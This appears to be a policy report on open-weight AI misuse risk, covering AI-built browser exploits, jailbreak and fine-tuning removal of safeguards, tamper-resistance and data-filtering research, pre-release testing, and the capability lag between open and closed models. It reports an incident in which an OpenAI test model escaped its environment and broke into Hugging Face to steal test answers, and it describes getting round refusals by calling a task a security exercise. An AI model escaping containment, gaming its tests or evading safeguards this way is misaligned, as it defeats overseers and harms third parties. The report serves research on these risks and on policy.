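OpenAI's finding that no model could complete a multi-stage attack without hints went out of date within about a year. In October 2026 the security research firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 such attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular's scenarios differ from OpenAI's, so the scores are not directly comparable.

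Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. OpenAI had tried something similar and gained little, because its model was too unreliable at long tasks of any kind. As developers make models more reliable for ordinary work, unreliability also becomes less of an obstacle for attackers.

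Weaker models have also improved. The security company Forescout tested 50 open, commercial and underground models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that half could produce a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) without human help. A year earlier, 93 per cent had failed.

Estimates of what open models can do may be out of date within weeks. In the summer of 2026, Epoch AI wrote that open-weight models could not yet hack as well as the most advanced closed ones. At the end of August, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which could carry out attacks that no earlier open model could. It still trailed the most advanced closed models, and both Epoch AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the lag in hacking at several months.

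The biology result is probably out of date too. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as having reached the High level in biology. GPT-5 came out a month later, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 has since matched it on Epoch AI's general index. If open models' skill in biology has kept pace with their general ability, the best of them passed the High level in 2026. Repeating OpenAI's tests on a current open-weight model would be one of the most useful things a government could do before deciding on a rule.

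### Turning published fixes into attacks

Software companies often publish the code for a security fix before the repaired version reaches users. During this interval, known as the patch gap, attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw. In the past, building an exploit from the fix before users received the repaired version took considerable expertise.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this work. Their team at Epoch AI tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, using only information public when each version of the Firefox browser came out. The model had up to 48 hours for each attack, and the team ran the attacks offline.

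For each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, GLM-5.3 built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The computing cost about $1,000 per version. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which the team reported to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, although the team spent about $100,000 on them.

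The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox work, including early tests and building the offline environment. That is more than $16,000 for each of the six versions. An attacker who reused the same set-up would bring the average cost closer to $1,000 with each new attack, and one who could copy someone else's would start at $1,000. Many unsophisticated hackers also lack the knowledge that Epoch AI's researchers had to build such a set-up.

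How much of this risk is marginal depends on what GLM-5.3 is compared with. Anthropic reports that its closed Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes, so the ability was not new, but Anthropic had given that model only to selected organisations. GLM-5.3 may have been the first model with this ability that an ordinary criminal could get.

The comparison with closed models on general sale depends on how well those models' safeguards work. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues had a similar experience. When they described their task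 as a security exercise, neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model refused or stopped them.

### Demonstrated ability and observed harm

Epoch AI's study shows what an attacker could do. For some months in 2026, however, officials saw the ability to attack grow without a matching rise in harm. Software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but in September *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported no comparable rise in attacks.

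Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers had used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out the steps of an intrusion by itself, against organisations in several sectors. Developers built these programs for security teams to test their own defences. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

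The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which offer unauthorised access to closed models. The agency did not say how many attacks involved open models and how many involved resellers, so its account confirms that attackers use open models but cannot show how much harm a rule on open weights would have prevented.

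The attacks also differed from what Epoch AI demonstrated. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten access keys and unprotected interfaces, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. AI let attackers search for these weaknesses faster and more thoroughly, at low cost. Older open models may be good enough for that, and nobody can withdraw them. A rule that covers only new releases above a high capability threshold could therefore prevent the attacks that Epoch AI warns about but not most of those the NCSC has seen.

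### Which attackers gain most

An assessor can estimate the harm a rule would avert in a year by considering one group of attackers at a time and adding up the results:

harm averted = N × A × Δp × H × s

N is the number of attackers in the group who would use the model, and A is the number of attempts each makes per year. Δp is the increase in the chance that an attempt succeeds, H is the average harm from a success, and s is the share of the added harm that the rule would stop. Laboratory tests help estimate only Δp. If the model also makes attempts cheaper, A rises, and the assessor has to count the extra attempts separately.

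How much harm a rule prevents depends partly on who the attackers are, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 2,000 low-skilled criminals make 50 attempts a year each, the model raises their success rate from 1 to 1.5 per cent, and each success costs the victim $20,000. The model then adds 500 successful attacks and $10 million of harm a year. Suppose also that 20 expert state teams make 50 attempts a year each, the model raises their success rate from 40 to 41 per cent, and each success costs the victim $1 million. That adds 10 successful attacks and another $10 million of harm. If the rule stops 30 per cent of the added harm from criminals but only 5 per cent of that from state teams, because states can get a comparable model elsewhere, it prevents $3 million of harm from criminals and $500,000 from state teams.

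Developers rarely say clearly which attackers they have in mind. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attackers' technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. OpenAI assumed an expert with millions of dollars, while Epoch AI assumed a much less capable hacker, so the two studies provide values of Δp for different groups.

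| Attacker | Main limit today | What a capable open-weight model adds | What a rule could avert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice acting alone | Skill | Attacks that they could not design themselves | Much, if no similar model is easy to get |
| Ordinary criminal group | Skilled staff and time | Cheaper attacks on many more targets | Some, though resellers offer closed models |
| Skilled group or smaller state | Specialists and money | More attempts, with no developer watching | Some, unless they saved a copy |
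| Leading state | Few limits | Lower costs | Little, since they can build their own tools |

An NCSC assessment of the threat up to 2027 supports this ordering. The agency expected only highly capable states to exploit AI's full potential in advanced operations, while most other groups would adapt commercial and open-source models. People in the middle of the table probably gain most from open weights now, because they can install and run a framework but could not have written the exploits. Novices will gain more as the tools become easier to use. Forescout found that the best models it tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.5, no longer needed complex prompts to find and exploit flaws.

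Attackers who can't afford the hardware to run GLM-5.3 can pay a company that hosts it, as Epoch AI's team did. A rule requiring these hosts to watch for attacks might therefore stop novices and ordinary criminals while burdening other users little. It would do less to stop groups with the money and skill to run the model themselves.

In biology, a novice may understand every instruction and still fail in the laboratory, and a state weapons programme already employs specialists. The greatest concern is a small group with some scientific training, for which good advice could make up for missing expertise. Such groups are rare, so N is small and nobody can measure Δp directly, but H could be millions of deaths. If ten such groups each made one attempt a year, and a model raised their chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the model would add an average of one successful attack every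 thousand years. At a million deaths per attack, that is an average of 1,000 deaths a year. If Δp were ten times smaller, the average would be 100, and no existing test can distinguish between these two values of Δp.

### The objection to a rising baseline

The most common criticism of marginal risk is the "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases add up unnoticed. In SecureBio's tests, for example, the fine-tuned gpt-oss model scored three to five points above an existing open model. If five successive releases each added four points, scores would rise by 20 points, yet each developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

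Defenders of the measure can correctly reply that blocking a single release averts little harm if an equivalent model is already available, however high the total risk has become. But a government that adopts a rule is deciding about every release the rule will cover, so it should compare a future with all of those releases to a future without them. That comparison includes the combined effect of the small increases in risk. Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows it, since the framework accepts hypothetical baselines as well as the status quo.

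Another reply is that defences also improve. An exploit for last year's browser is of little use once users have updated, so adding up past increases in risk can overstate the current risk. This reply applies better to software than to biology, where knowledge of how to make a pathogen does not go out of date.

A fixed ceiling stops the gradual climb more directly. OpenAI used one alongside its marginal comparison when it checked whether gpt-oss reached the High level. But a ceiling only limits developers who accept it. Once a developer elsewhere publishes a model above the ceiling, keeping others below it prevents much less harm, and pressure to raise the ceiling will grow.

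Zhang points out that marginal comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. A regulator could provide one by choosing a date and comparing every later release with the open models available then, as well as with the latest ones. The first comparison would show how much the risk has risen since that date, and the second would show how much of the risk a decision on the new model could still affect. Neither covers kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of, a limit that Kapoor and colleagues admit.

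### Whether wide access favours attackers or defenders

The estimates so far leave out the harm that open models prevent. Attackers and defenders in computer security use the same skills. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, compares this to medicine, where doctors can't learn to treat poisoning without learning how poisons work. A rule that restricts open weights could increase the number of successful attacks if those weights help defenders more than attackers.

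Attackers have some built-in advantages. They need only one way in, while defenders have to protect every entrance. They can also tolerate an unreliable tool, since a failed attempt does them little harm. But a hospital that lets an unreliable AI agent reconfigure its network risks shutting down its own systems. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and expected attacks to grow as a result. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the same view, at least for the short term.

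Defenders have advantages too, because they can examine their own systems from the inside and fix a flaw before anyone else knows about it. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand in a single month. Mozilla argues in *The zero-days are numbered* that software makers could previously only hope to make exploits too expensive for most attackers, but that defenders now have a chance to win decisively.

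Most of this evidence shows the value of powerful AI in general, and little of it is specific to open weights. The 10,000 vulnerabilities were found with a closed model that Anthropic shared with chosen partners. A government could accept every claim about AI's value to defenders and still conclude that restricted access provides most of that value.

An incident in July 2026 is better evidence for open weights. During a security test at OpenAI, an unreleased model with its safeguards off escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. Hugging Face's investigators first turned to closed models, but the providers' safety filters flagged their questions as an attack and blocked them. According to fdaudens, in *The Attack, the Defender and the Same AI Capability*, they then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which also kept sensitive commands and passwords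 within the company. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. A closed provider could have solved the problem by approving Hugging Face in advance, but smaller organisations may not know they need approval until someone attacks them.

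Whether wide access helps also depends on how quickly a defender can act. When a software maker repairs a flaw in public, attackers can use the repair to find the flaw and target users who haven't installed the update. A surge in fixes therefore creates more of these periods of exposure, called patch gaps. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, but Epoch AI's fastest attack took 12 hours. Large software companies can shorten the gap by keeping fixes private until release, while a small clinic with old equipment may take months to install an update, if one exists. Wide access to capable models probably helps large software companies and harms places like the clinic in the short run. Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance.

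Wide access to models helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. Protecting a population with a vaccine takes longer than updating software, because the vaccine has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution. The scientists who develop vaccines and treatments are also easier to identify than everyone who runs a computer, so the provider of a closed model could vet many of them and give them access to its most sensitive functions. That would still leave out some researchers, especially in countries that the provider does not serve. One argument for openness is that an attacker also has to obtain materials and do difficult practical work, and governments can intervene at those points without restricting any model.

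A short delay before publishing weights is more useful in cybersecurity than in biology. Software makers can repair many flaws in a few weeks or months, but the same delay would hardly help vaccine developers unless governments had already prepared the factories, laboratories and disease surveillance needed to use it.

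## Testing whether pre-release checks and safeguards could replace a restriction

A restriction is hard to justify if a milder requirement would prevent the same misuse. The government could instead require tests before release, or safeguards that keep working after publication. The effectiveness of either requirement depends on how well safeguards work once an attacker has the weights.

### Which safeguards survive publication

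The table shows what happens to the main built-in and external safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (2025) also distinguishes between these two types in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*.

| Safeguard | Closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can see how customers use the model | Lost, unless a hosting company watches |
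| Account bans | The developer can cut off a customer | Lost, unless a hosting company does it |
| External filters | The developer checks requests and answers | Users can switch the filters off |
| Trained refusals | Some users find ways around them | They stay in the weights, but further training can remove them |
| Missing knowledge | The model cannot recall what it never learned | It stays missing until someone teaches the model |

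External filters still have some value. A company that builds a homework helper on an open model will probably leave the filter on, which prevents accidents and stops some unskilled users. An assessor should assume that filters won't stop an attacker who is determined to remove them.

Refusals are not much more durable. In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said that Hugging Face had about 7,000 models whose safeguards people had deliberately removed. Unskilled attackers do not have to remove the safeguards themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, that a skilled team can strip a model once and share the result with everyone. A built-in safeguard therefore has to withstand the most skilled people willing to publish an altered copy, not just the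 typical attacker.

### Filtering dangerous material from the training data

A developer can remove text about a dangerous subject before training so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The team's software searched every document for terms common in writing about biological threats, and about 8 per cent contained at least two. The strictest version of the filter removed all of these documents. In another version, a small language model reviewed some of them and kept the harmless ones.

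The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about biological threats. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights) of further training on 300 million fragments of threat-related text. Safeguards added after training failed after less than a tenth as much further training. The two-stage filter used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model.

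Ten thousand training steps is still a low barrier for anyone with the right data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) puts the computing cost of one adversarial training run at about $50. A run on a much larger model would cost more, but the attacker would also gain more from it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it is unclear whether the difficulty of collecting suitable training text would deter attackers.

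O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could also use dangerous information they had never learned when the relevant text was supplied with a question. Many people now connect models to web search, which can supply such text. Filtering probably does more to stop a novice, who doesn't know which papers to look for, than a trained biologist who does. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model ignorant of a field would also search it less well, as human novices do, but they know of no test of this in large models.

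Filtering training data works best when the dangerous knowledge is a distinct subject, such as virology. Hacking draws on the same programming skills that make a model useful, and removing documents about hacking would not have stopped GLM-5.3 from learning it through practice. Even in biology, results depend on how the filtering is done. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, and that developers disclose too little about their filters for anyone to compare them properly.

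Filters also discard useful text, because dangerous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) address this by removing individual fragments instead of whole documents.

### Training for resistance to tampering

Developers can also try to protect a model that has already learned something dangerous. Some methods simulate an attacker's fine-tuning and adjust the weights until the simulated attack fails. Others disrupt the model's internal processing of a harmful subject so that it can no longer use what it has learned.

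*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. Five of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened. The team scored how fully and convincingly each model answered harmful requests, from 0 to 1, and excluded any attack that lowered the model's score on a general test by more than a tenth. Every model, including the hardened ones, scored at least 0.74 under the most effective attack.

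Developers of these methods often report that their models withstand thousands of steps of hostile training. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers do the testing, the best methods last only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The safeguards probably fail because they mostly suppress knowledge without erasing it, so an attacker has little to reteach.

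Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, built the safeguard into pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from text. They trained models with up to a billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the text and trained on the rest, but every 50 steps they added a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. An attacker then needed 2.09 million fragments of medical text to bring the largest model up to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 100,000 after filtering alone. The added steps multiplied the amount of text an attacker needed by three in the smallest model and by twenty in the largest.

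Two million fragments is still only about 15 to 20 books' worth of text, and far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, even though Glarou and Jaggi added a defence on top of filtering. But the two teams used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi's attacker only had to make the model predict medical prose as well as an unfiltered model does, while O'Brien and colleagues looked at answers to specialist questions. A law that required a model to "resist 10,000 steps" would mean very little unless it also specified the test.

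### Keeping risky knowledge in removable modules

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to keep that knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can remove. The research came from AE Studio, working with Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer of the model for every risky subject. Training on virology text always updates the virology modules but only sometimes updates the shared weights. Deleting those modules later removes much of what the model knows about virology.

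In the main experiment, the team trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion fragments of general text and about 40 million fragments on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. By switching modules on and off, they made this one model behave like five models trained on differently filtered data, with a fifth of the training. After they deleted a module, the model was about as hard to retrain on that subject as a filtered model. A model that had learned the subject and then gone through "unlearning" recovered most of its ability when retrained.

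GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels. With its modules deleted, the GRAM model predicted risky text about as well as an ordinary model does 60 per cent of the way through training. The filtered model did about as well as an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through, because unlabelled documents on risky subjects had slipped past the filter. A frontier developer with trillions of fragments to sort will always miss some labels, so coping with missing labels may be GRAM's main advantage.

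For an open release, the developer could delete the risky modules, publish the rest and offer the full model to vetted laboratories through an API. The public would get a useful model without the most dangerous knowledge, which is much of what a restriction is meant to achieve. In July, Amodei cited the research as a reason to use tests to determine whether open models can be made safer.

No developer has shown that this works at the frontier. The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion. The simulated attacker had only about half a million fragments of text to retrain the model on. Nobody knows whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

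As models grow, those without a module fall further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subject. This trend is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues add that the bigger models are still better at that subject in absolute terms than the smaller ones. Misuse risk depends on absolute ability, so the widening gap alone does not show that larger models are safer.

### What a useful pre-release test would include

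Since none of these safeguards is reliable enough to assume that it works, somebody has to test each model that might be dangerous. Inspecting the training process is not a practical substitute. Cryptographic methods could in principle prove that a developer left certain data out, but Casper and colleagues consider them far too expensive for large models. A regulator would have to judge the finished model. A useful test would include the following:

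- **Access to the weights.** Outside testers need to alter the model, not just send it questions. The UK AI Security Institute ranks full-access audits and careful selection of training data as two of the most important measures available.
- **Several kinds of tampering.** A safeguard that resists one method may fail against another. Testers should also check that the altered model still works, because one that agrees to everything but has lost its skills is not much of a threat.
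- **Realistic tools.** Testers should give the model web search, relevant documents and software for carrying out long tasks. Otherwise a filtered model will look safer than it is.
- **A comparison with existing models.** Testers should report the model's marginal risk and whether it exceeds a fixed ceiling.
- **Rules for repeating the test.** Tse and colleagues recommend new tests of the affected parts when the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release changes materially.

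Tse and colleagues propose three zones for deciding whether and how to release a model after testing. A developer may publish a green model in full, must add extra safeguards to a yellow one and stage or limit its release, and must suspend the release of a red one. They want stricter capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones but leave the exact boundary to overall judgement, so two assessors could place the same model in different zones.

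They also tie the amount of testing to how a model compares with the closed frontier, with only light measures for models well below it. This saves effort, but the frontier keeps advancing. A model well below the frontier in 2028 may be better at hacking than any model available today, so the rule would also need an absolute limit.

### What developers test and disclose now

A legal duty to run such tests would change little if developers already ran them. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, May 2026), a review published by the research organisation RAND, covered 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It compared developers' practices with a set of evaluation criteria designed for the particular risks of open weights. One family met all of the criteria, and most met none.

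Casper and colleagues found a similar pattern in the documents for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025. The documents for six models mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only OpenAI reported testing a version of its model, gpt-oss, that it had deliberately made dangerous. None of the documents mentioned training a model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. Some developers may have done more than they reported, but a regulator or customer has no way to know.

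Model cards, the documents that accompany a download, do little to fill the gap. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found a card for 498, safety-related content for 376, and an acceptable-use policy for only 106. Safety sections often consisted of general warnings that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing how anyone had tested it. More popular models were no better documented.

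Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that lists which earlier models contributed to a new one, where its safety training came from, and how the new model performed in specified tests. The card would help a hospital or software company choose a model and help a regulator identify other models that might share a newly discovered flaw, but it would not stop an attacker.

### What the duties would cost large and small developers

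Filtering training data is cheap for a developer that trains its own model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering took 80 specialised chips about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost about $14,000 at $5 per chip-hour. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on roughly 55 times as much text, so the same filter would cost about $800,000 if the cost rose in proportion. That is a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars it can cost to develop a leading model. The larger financial risk is that the developer discovers only after training that the filter failed, and may then have to start again.

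Most small developers adapt somebody else's model and cannot filter its original training data, so a filtering duty has to fall on the company that trained the base model. Rules could reasonably require a small developer to name the base model, describe its own changes and repeat tests whose results those changes might affect.

Testing costs vary more. Hossain and colleagues' method requires 360 training runs per model, covering nine attacks with 40 settings each. If each run cost $50, the total would be $18,000, and their software is free. Expert tests of dangerous skills cost far more. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 studying attacks on a single browser, so ten exercises of that size would cost at least $1 million. That is about 0.3 per cent of a $300 million development budget, but half the budget of a start-up that spends $2 million on a model.

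A delay also hurts a small company more than a large one. A large laboratory can earn money from its other products during a month of testing, but a start-up may have only one model, and a competitor could release a better one first.

These differences are a reason to exempt weak models but not small companies as such, because a start-up can cheaply produce a dangerous model by distilling or adapting a stronger one. The law could instead begin with an inexpensive screening test and require the full examination only for models that come close to a danger threshold. A public body could carry out the expensive part for developers that can't afford it. In *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) argue that tests should yield meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden, and this approach would fit that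 principle. The large majority of open-weight models would pass the screening and need no restriction.

### Which risks would still call for delay or restriction

Sexual images made without consent are already a serious harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Blocking a new image model would prevent little of this abuse, since older models remain available. Requiring developers to filter the training data of new models would at least avoid giving abusers better tools. Only two of six image and video models often used for deepfakes had documentation that mentioned selecting training data for safety.

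The risk of cyberattacks is the strongest reason to delay a release, if the model is far more capable than those attackers can already download. No safeguard that lasts after release can block attacks while still allowing defensive use, and testing can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot remove it. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group, and finally as published weights. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox came after that process, so a short delay does not remove the danger. The test results should help determine how long the delay lasts.

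Biological weapons are the strongest case for a restriction, since a short delay would hardly help vaccine developers. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly with widely available materials. If a model gives serious help with this after being tampered with, and no comparable model is already public, the developer should not publish the weights in that form. The developer could still offer the model through a monitored service, or train a version on filtered data and submit that for testing. Because the data has to be filtered before training, developers would need to know the test and the limit well in advance.

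## Measuring the gap between open and closed models

How far open-weight models trail closed ones affects how long a release should wait and how much a restriction could prevent. Estimates from 2026 range from two to ten months. Most of that spread comes from what researchers compared and how they counted, so an assessor needs to know the method behind a figure before using it.

### Points and months

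Both versions of the capability gap, in points and in time, have a simple formula. If C(t) and O(t) are the highest scores that closed and open-weight models have reached by date t, then

gap in points = C(t) − O(t)

lag = t − (the first date on which C was at least O(t))

Both calculations need one scale that covers models released years apart. A single benchmark cannot provide it, because strong models all score near 100 per cent on an easy test and weak ones all score near zero on a hard test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Software gives each model a capability M, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. It then adjusts these numbers until the following formula predicts the actual scores as closely as possible:

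expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(M − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on that benchmark. If the slope is 0.2, a model 8 points stronger should score 83 per cent, and one 8 points weaker should score 17 per cent. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two values define the scale for all other scores.

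The measured gap can change even when no one releases a model, because new results can change old scores. In October 2025, Epoch AI scored Kimi K2 at 134.8 and OpenAI's o3 at 144.2. By May 2026, their scores were 140.6 and 147.3, and the gap had shrunk from 9.3 points to 6.7.

### A worked example from April 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 151.60. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, scored slightly lower, at 150.21. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored higher, at 153.45. Kimi K2.6 came out 153 days after Gemini 3 Pro, a lag of about five months.

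The best closed model on general sale that day was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.73, so the gap was 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 7.8 points. The table also includes the day before Kimi K2.6 was released, when the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

| Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap in points | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
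| 19 April | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.73) | GLM-5.1 (149.94) | 7.8 | 255 days, since GPT-5 |
| 20 April | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.73) | Kimi K2.6 (151.60) | 6.1 | 153 days, since Gemini 3 Pro |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.35) | Kimi K2.6 (151.60) | 7.8 | 156 days, since Gemini 3 Pro |

The gap in points was the same on 19 and 23 April, but the lag was 99 days shorter on the second date. Closed models had hardly improved on this index between August and mid-November 2025, so an open model that scored 1.7 points more could shorten the lag by that whole period. A lag depends heavily on when closed developers release their models. The gap in points avoids this problem but means little to anyone who doesn't know the index.

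The margin of error makes the lag much less certain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.44 to 159.28. If the lower figure is right, the lag would be more than eight months, because GPT-5 had passed that score by August 2025. If the upper figure is right, there would be no lag, because no closed model on general sale had reached that score by 20 April. Kimi K2.6 would then have ranked first until GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days later.

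This range is too wide, because it treats the closed models' scores as exact and ignores errors that the models share. For example, if the index includes benchmarks on which every recent model does unusually well, the scores rise together and the order stays the same. To account for this, Epoch AI repeatedly resamples its benchmark results at random, recalculates the index, and compares the two models within each sample. It counts an open model as having caught up if that model scores higher than the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the samples.

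By that rule, open-weight models trailed by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months. In the four-month figure, then, an open model counts as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer clearly better. That standard is reasonable for warning about misuse, but too generous for claiming that an open model is just as good.

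### Looking back and looking forward

These lags are measured backward from an open model to the closed model it matches. Defenders want to know the forward-looking lag, which is how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. The two lags are equal once an open model has caught up. By some measures, DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview in January 2025, after 130 days, but nobody could have known that number when o1-preview was released in September 2024.

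The backward-looking lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) tracks this with the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, counting from the day each model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, though still the best open-weight model. An average over every day, like Epoch AI's, includes this waiting time and tends to be longer than an average of lags at release.

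Forward-looking estimates make recent catch-up times look too short if they leave out closed models that no open model has matched yet, because only the quick catch-ups have finished. For example, no open model has matched Claude Fable 5.2, the closed leader since November, and nobody knows how long that will take.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, who work with the research firm SemiAnalysis, used the forward-looking approach in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026). They divided the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks. In the era of reasoning models, which began with o1-preview, open models took 8.5 months to close the initial gap. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each era.

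That conclusion depends on the choice of benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues credit an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025 with closing the gap to o1-preview, but on Raschka's index the original R1 had already closed it in January. The ECI also puts the original R1 above o1-preview. If open models needed only 130 days (about 4.3 months) to catch up in the reasoning era, the gaps of 4.8 and six months in the agent era are slightly longer, and there has been no recent speed-up.

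### Estimates of general ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models were "around 3 months" behind closed ones. Its calculation gave a lag of 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and a gap of 7 points on the index, with an interval from 0 to 14. The calculation covered January 2023 to October 2025 and measured how long open models took to reach each level of the index, counting near ties as a match. For example, Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as matching GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months. At other times there was no gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

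The increase from three months in that estimate to four months in Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate is weak evidence that the gap widened. Four months is within the earlier estimate's margin of error, and the later estimate used a different method and covered a much shorter period.

The average gap in the first five months of 2026 was 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 11. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gain takes almost seven months, which is closer to the strict estimate of six months than to the headline estimate of four.

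The conversion fails when progress speeds up. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on the ECI (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Kimi K3.1 Pro is level with Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index. If that also holds on the ECI, the gap in November was again about 8 points, but closed developers had gained those points in about ten weeks instead of seven months. The difference in ability can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

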